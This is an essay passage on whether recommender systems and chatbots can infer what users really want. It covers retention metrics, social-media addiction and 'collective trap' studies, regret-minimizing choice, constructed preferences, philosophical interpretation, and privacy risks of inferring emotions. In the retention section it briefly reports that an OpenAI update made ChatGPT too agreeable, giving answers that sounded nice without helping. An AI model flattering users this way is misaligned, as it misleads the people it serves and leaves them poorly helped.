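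Sometimes a conversation would mainly correct a false belief. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a minor offense failed to appear. An analyst who assumed people do what they want would conclude they wanted to skip court. But when researchers redesigned the form so that the time and place of the hearing were easy to find, missed appearances fell by seven percentage points. The people who appeared because of the redesign apparently already wanted to appear, or at least to avoid the consequences of not appearing, and would have misunderstood the old form.

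Other decisions are harder to sort into beliefs and wishes. Ludwig and colleagues imagine a mother choosing a school for her child. She may not fully understand her own preferences, may have trouble putting them into words, or may be wrong about them. If she talks to an algorithm for an hour and then picks a school, the algorithm may have uncovered a preference she already had, or the conversation may have created one.

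Save More Tomorrow raises the same question. The consultant had noticed that most workers did nothing when his software recommended the highest savings rate allowed, so he first asked how much more they were willing to save and capped his suggestion at 5 percent unless they volunteered a larger increase. He may have helped people act on a wish they already had. In a survey that Ludwig and colleagues cite, more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. But a consultant who began by asking about credit card debt might have given the same people a different plan, and they might have been just as satisfied with it.

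Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether a decision is stable by giving a small random sample of users other suggestions and other descriptions of the same choice. If their decisions stayed the same, a designer might conclude that the users had reached reflective equilibrium. Many decisions would fail this test. In a classic study, 85% of students said they would spend the last \$1 million of a \$10 million budget on a plane that a competitor had already outdone. When the question didn't mention the money already spent, most said they would not. Ludwig and colleagues call their test imperfect, and a decision can be stable for bad reasons, such as stubbornness or a very persuasive first conversation.

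A stricter test would vary the conversation. Suppose a city randomly assigns parents to one of two advisers, which have the same facts about every school. One starts by asking about exam results, the other about friendships. In the first group, 60% of parents choose the more academic school, compared with 35% in the second. Apart from chance variation, at least a quarter of the parents would have chosen differently with the other adviser. Equal percentages wouldn't rule out influence, because switching advisers might have changed equal numbers of choices in each direction, or both advisers might have pushed everyone the same way.

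A preference that someone forms in conversation isn't necessarily worse than one they had before. A person who has never thought about retirement may have no settled view to uncover, and may be glad to have one afterwards. But if the same mother would calmly stand by the academic school after one conversation and by the friendly school after the other, she has two considered preferences. There is then no single answer to what she really wants, even if she has thought carefully and answers every question honestly.

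## Must a system recover the mental state at all?

Perhaps a recommender doesn't need to find out what people really want, if a mother can calmly hold different preferences about her child's school depending on who advised her. Skeptics give four reasons for not trying. Predicting behavior may be enough to serve people well, and so may a rough idea of their motives. There may be no definite preference to find, and a machine that could find one might endanger its users.

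### When return visits are enough

Platforms have good evidence that ranking by predicted engagement improves user retention. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected this evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drawing on public documents and a workshop with people from seven large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. The ranked feeds also took post quality into account, so predicted engagement may not explain the whole difference.

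Retention can also reveal mistakes that clicks don't. For a random group of users, Facebook once removed several quality measures from its ranking, including one that held back clickbait. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it moved "trashy" or tabloid-style videos down its rankings. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Neither company needed a model of users' disappointment to detect these effects. Swapping the positions of two headlines can't show which one misleads people, but retention might, because readers who feel cheated may visit less often.

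Two years is a long time to wait for a result, so engineers look for earlier signs. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a recommender trained on signals from people's next few actions, such as negative reactions. These signals arrive sooner and are far more plentiful than retention data. The recommender improved both engagement and retention in live tests, but according to the paper, a fixed substitute for retention can become outdated as people's interests change.

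Many companies treat retention as a sign of satisfaction. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) describes better retention as a way to improve long-term satisfaction, and adds that loyal users give a platform more opportunities to make money. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that the chatbot is useful. It also admits that an update earlier that year made the chatbot too agreeable, so its answers sometimes sounded nice without being helpful. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness.

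A simple model shows when retention can stand in for value. Suppose a person's tendency to return is

$$V + D - A,$$

where $V$ is the value they would endorse on reflection, $D$ is their dependence on the app, and $A$ is the appeal of the alternatives. If a platform compares two rankings, and $D$ and $A$ are the same under both, the ranking that brings more people back is the better one. The platform can choose it without ever measuring $V$. The method fails when a ranking changes $D$ or $A$. It also can't show whether $V$ is high or low, because a person with few alternatives may return often to an app they barely value.

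### Dependence and missing alternatives

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, describe a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They paid some participants to use social media less for three weeks, and these participants kept using it less after the payments stopped. Others received an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own use. 89% used the tool, and the group as a whole cut its social media use. Allcott and colleagues combined these results with an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

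Participants varied widely around that average. In the model, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than an hour for another 32%. Two people who visit equally often may therefore differ by most of an hour in how much of that use they want. These figures depend on the model's assumption that people's plans for their future use are a better guide to their wishes than what they later do. But whatever the exact numbers, the lasting effect of the payments suggests that tempting content could also build a habit, which would register as a success on a platform that measures retention.

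Even people with perfect self-control may keep returning to a product they wish did not exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. TikTok users valued four weeks of access at an average of \$55 if other people kept using it. But the same users would have paid an average of \$24 to switch TikTok off for everyone on their campus, including themselves.

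Suppose we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero. Using TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −\$24, and giving it up alone is worth

$$-24 - 55 = -79$$

dollars. Users stay because losing \$24 is better than losing \$79. When the researchers asked why they used something they wanted everyone to lose, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

The researchers ruled out the objection that people simply enjoy saying no to technology. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, applied the same method to map apps and found that users were much better off with them. It also found that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off without the platform. The students were answering about a shutdown that might never happen, although those who thought it more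 likely valued the platforms even less. Campuses may also be unusual, since most people don't live among thousands of others their own age.

A company in this position could keep more users by making it more unpleasant to stay away, for example by hiding posts from people without an account. Understanding each user's mind better would not solve the students' problem either, because changing one person's feed cannot make the rest of the campus leave.

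Checking periodically whether retention still goes with well-being can require very large experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to a ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations reliably, an experiment needs about $16/d^2$ people in each group, or 6,400 for a difference of 0.05 and 160,000 for a difference of 0.01. If only 2% of users answer a survey, detecting the smaller difference would require sending it to 8 million people in each group.

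### Choosing without knowing the motive

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what a person lost by following a recommendation. In research on recommenders, the term usually refers to what a system loses while it experiments with different options. The user's regret can help a system act well when it only partly knows that person's motives.

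Suppose the smart pantry has detected its owner's craving for Doritos but can't determine whether the owner endorses or regrets it. It can order a large bag, a small bag or nothing. The table gives invented values of each order to the owner. The last column gives the most the owner could lose from that order compared with the best order for their true state of mind.

| Order | Endorsed craving | Regretted craving | Largest regret |
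|---|---|---|---|
| Large bag | 3 | −5 | 5 |
| Small bag | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The large bag is best if the owner endorses the craving, and ordering nothing is best if the owner regrets it. In either case, the small bag falls short of the best option by 1. A pantry that minimizes the largest possible shortfall will therefore order the small bag, without determining which motive is real. Learning the motive would improve on the small bag by 1, so the pantry should ask only if the question would bother the owner by less than that.

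If the pantry can estimate the probability $q$ that the owner endorses the craving, it can compare expected values instead. The large bag is worth $3q - 5(1-q) = 8q - 5$ on average, and the small bag $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$. The large bag is better only if

$$8q - 5 > 3q - 1,$$

which means that $q$ is more than 0.8. The small bag is better than nothing if $q$ is more than one third.

The pantry doesn't need an exact value of $q$ to use these limits. If surveys and purchases show that $q$ is between 0.4 and 0.7, $q$ is only partially identified, but the small bag is the best order at every value in that range. If the range is 0.6 to 0.9, the best order is uncertain. The small bag could then give the owner up to 0.5 less expected value than the large one, while the large bag could give up to 1 less than the small one, so the small bag is still the safer choice.

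Kleinberg and colleagues recommend a psychological uncertainty interval for this kind of use, comparing it to the margin of error around a statistical estimate. Their example is an automated pantry that orders fruit and vegetables freely but allows for several possible motives for eating Doritos. Unlike a margin of error, this interval does not necessarily shrink as more records come in.

The method needs values as well as probabilities, and a record of purchases does not supply the values. If the owner loses 2 instead of 5 when they regret a large bag, the large bag becomes the better choice once $q$ passes 0.5. The analyst also has to exclude bizarre motives. No order is safe if the owner might secretly hate everything they seem to enjoy, as in the negated pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct.

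Another weakness of minimizing the largest regret is that an option nobody should choose can change the answer. Suppose the shop also sells a crate of Doritos, worth 10 if the owner endorses the craving and −20 if they regret it. The largest regrets are then 20 for the crate, 10 for ordering nothing, 8 for the small bag and 7 for the large one. Adding the crate makes the pantry switch to the large bag, even though it still would not order the crate. A designer can avoid this by using a range for $q$. With $q$ between 0.4 and 0.7, the crate is worth at most 1 on average and always less than the small bag at the same $q$, so the small bag remains best throughout the range.

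Small bags are also convenient because they lie between two extremes. A feed often has similar options, such as showing a post lower down or only once. A judge who must release or detain a defendant has fewer such options, so with partial knowledge either choice may carry a large possible regret.

### Preferences formed on the spot

The pantry example has so far assumed that the owner either endorses the craving or doesn't. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that cast doubt on even that assumption. They offered people pairs of gambles, such as a 99% chance of winning \$4 (otherwise losing \$1) and a 33% chance of winning \$16 (otherwise losing \$2). On average, the first gamble pays \$3.95 and the second \$3.94. Many people chose the safer gamble when they had to pick one, but asked a higher price for the riskier one when they had to sell each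 separately. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants asked more for the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

If people chose and priced by consulting an existing preference, their choices and prices should agree. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to argue that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and that how they are asked affects the result. The two repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers playing with their own money made the same reversals. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to explain the effect away, using real payments and other controls, but reported in 1979 that it persisted.

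Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman offered another explanation in 1990. They found that the reversals came mainly from people overpricing the riskier gamble, perhaps because the price and the prize are both amounts of money. On this account, people may have a stable preference that their choices reveal but their prices distort. If we trusted prices more than choices, however, the same result could support the opposite conclusion, so the experiment alone does not show which procedure reveals what people want.

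Some preferences are more stable. Someone who has hated licorice since childhood will probably reject it however a shop presents it. Preferences are most likely to depend on the question when the options are hard to compare, like two schools, or unfamiliar, like a video by someone the viewer has never heard of. In such cases, a recommender may help create the preference it is meant to discover.

Designers can still distinguish better and worse conditions for forming an opinion. Ludwig and colleagues point out that a doctor who has just seen a dozen positive cases in a row may misjudge the next patient, because people wrongly expect a run of results to end. A diagnosis made after a mixture of cases is probably closer to the doctor's considered judgment. We can prefer that diagnosis without assuming that the doctor already had a finished opinion about this patient. Kleinberg and colleagues,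 who also define preferences by deliberation, doubt that anyone can measure true preferences and question "what that might even mean."

### Is there a fact about what someone wants?

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a more radical doubt in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "rabbit parts that are still attached." If the linguist adjusts the rest of the dictionary to match, either translation fits everything the speaker would ever say. Quine concluded that neither is uniquely correct.

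An analyst who can't separate liking from habit usually assumes that a true answer exists but the data don't reveal it. Quine claimed that once all possible evidence is in, there is no further fact to be right or wrong about. His argument does not justify building a recommender that ignores the difference between enjoyment and anger, because a viewing log is a tiny part of the possible evidence. Two people who finish the same video may answer questions about it differently, describe it differently to their friends, and make different choices if the platform lets them avoid similar videos.

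Donald Davidson, who worked on decision-making experiments in the 1950s, studied the problem for beliefs as well as words. An interpreter has to work out what people believe and what their words mean together, because what they say depends on both. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that people are mostly consistent and mostly right. He accepted that more than one interpretation might remain, but compared them to measurements in Fahrenheit and Celsius, which use different numbers for the same temperature.

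Some of the ambiguity in behavioral data is harmless because it doesn't affect what a system should do. For example, adding a constant to the value of every film on a list leaves their ranking unchanged. But it does matter whether a person regrets a craving or endorses it, because an automated pantry would order a different bag of food in each case.

David Lewis thought that interpretation was more tightly constrained. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), he supposed that we had all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asked what would settle Karl's beliefs and desires. Lewis held that these beliefs and desires must give Karl good reasons for what he does and must be ones a person with his history could sensibly have. If anyone proved that two quite different interpretations met every known constraint perfectly, he said, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints.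 In 1983 he also excluded far-fetched desires, such as the desire to live a long time unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks.

Lewis's constraints resemble what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, but he regarded them as part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. If he was right, we need not take seriously the hypothesis that a man hates everything he pursues. But Lewis's confidence that further constraints exist is not an argument for them, and the known constraints help less with ordinary cases. Someone who eats a snack may enjoy it or may wish they had left it alone. Both are normal for people, so we need more evidence about the person to tell which is true.

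### What an accurate inference could be used for

People do not always want others to have better evidence about their minds. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a simple statistical model could infer private traits from the pages people had liked on Facebook. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model identified which was which 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay pages. A person can decide not to tell a company something and still reveal it through ordinary behavior. Inferred emotions may be even more sensitive, since people often conceal fear or loneliness from those who could take advantage of it.

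Evidence that such inferences make persuasion more effective is weaker. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to people's personalities produced up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than other advertisements. But Facebook's software influenced who saw each advertisement, and critics pointed out that the groups may have differed in other ways too.

Exploiting a weakness also doesn't require a theory of it. A shop can offer discounts on snacks at different hours and discover that they work best at 11 p.m. without knowing why. A feed doesn't need a theory either to provoke the anger and envy that Lerman describes. Protecting people requires more understanding, since the shop would have to know whether its late customers are weak-willed or have just finished a night shift. A ban on inferring mental states might therefore stop some of the protection and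 leave much of the exploitation in place. A good theory does add one danger, because a company could use it to predict people's weak moments in situations the company has never tested.

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it does not cover inferring sadness from viewing times. The act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm.

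Wrong inferences can do harm too. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's users are in serious distress, and a detector identifies 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it flags 90 who are in distress and 495 who are not, so only about 15% of the users it flags are in distress. This might be accurate enough for showing flagged users a helpline number, but it would be a poor reason to lock their accounts or contact their families.

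Doing without a detector also has a drawback, because the chatbot would treat those 100 distressed people like everyone else. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that one of its models had in rare cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was developing tools to detect distress. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the other users, about 65% of its warnings would be correct, but the list of flagged users would also be more valuable to an advertiser or a blackmailer. Greater accuracy reduces the harm from mistakes but increases the harm from misuse, so the case for building the detector depends on who can see its results and what they may do with them. OpenAI's reminders to take a break during long sessions avoid this conflict because they depend only on how much time has passed.

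### Leaving it to the user

People can also tell a system directly what to do. Ekstrand and Willemsen suggested letting users choose among several recommendation algorithms, or mark certain friends as "must read." With these controls, the system doesn't need to infer what users want. But participants in a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that at most a few percent of users adjust their feeds in any way other than following accounts.

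Low use does not prove that people are content with their feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) also reports that some people try to train the algorithm through their ordinary behavior instead. Defaults matter a great deal too. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when the counts were visible by default, but 35% left them hidden when they were hidden by default.

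If the groups were comparable, and everyone who changed the setting did so because they preferred the alternative, at least 0.72% of people prefer hidden counts and at least 65% prefer visible ones. The other 34% or so kept whichever default Meta gave them, so the share who prefer hidden counts is only partially identified, between 0.72% and 35%.

A few people's use of controls can improve the feed for many others. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it used simple negative feedback, such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post, to predict what people would dislike, users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%. People can also abuse controls that affect other people's feeds. Some users report posts that break no rules so that fewer people will see them.

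Allcott and colleagues' experiment suggests that people will use a control if it is easy to find and deals with a problem they recognize. The researchers propose that device makers regularly prompt people to consider setting limits, or set default limits that anyone can change. When a woman limits her use of an app to 30 minutes a day, the app does not have to infer whether she feels guilty or has an exam next week. It can treat the limit as an instruction, which it should follow even if the limit is poor evidence of her deepest wishes. But if she taps "ignore limit" at 11 p.m., she has given the app two conflicting instructions, and its designers have to decide which one it should follow.
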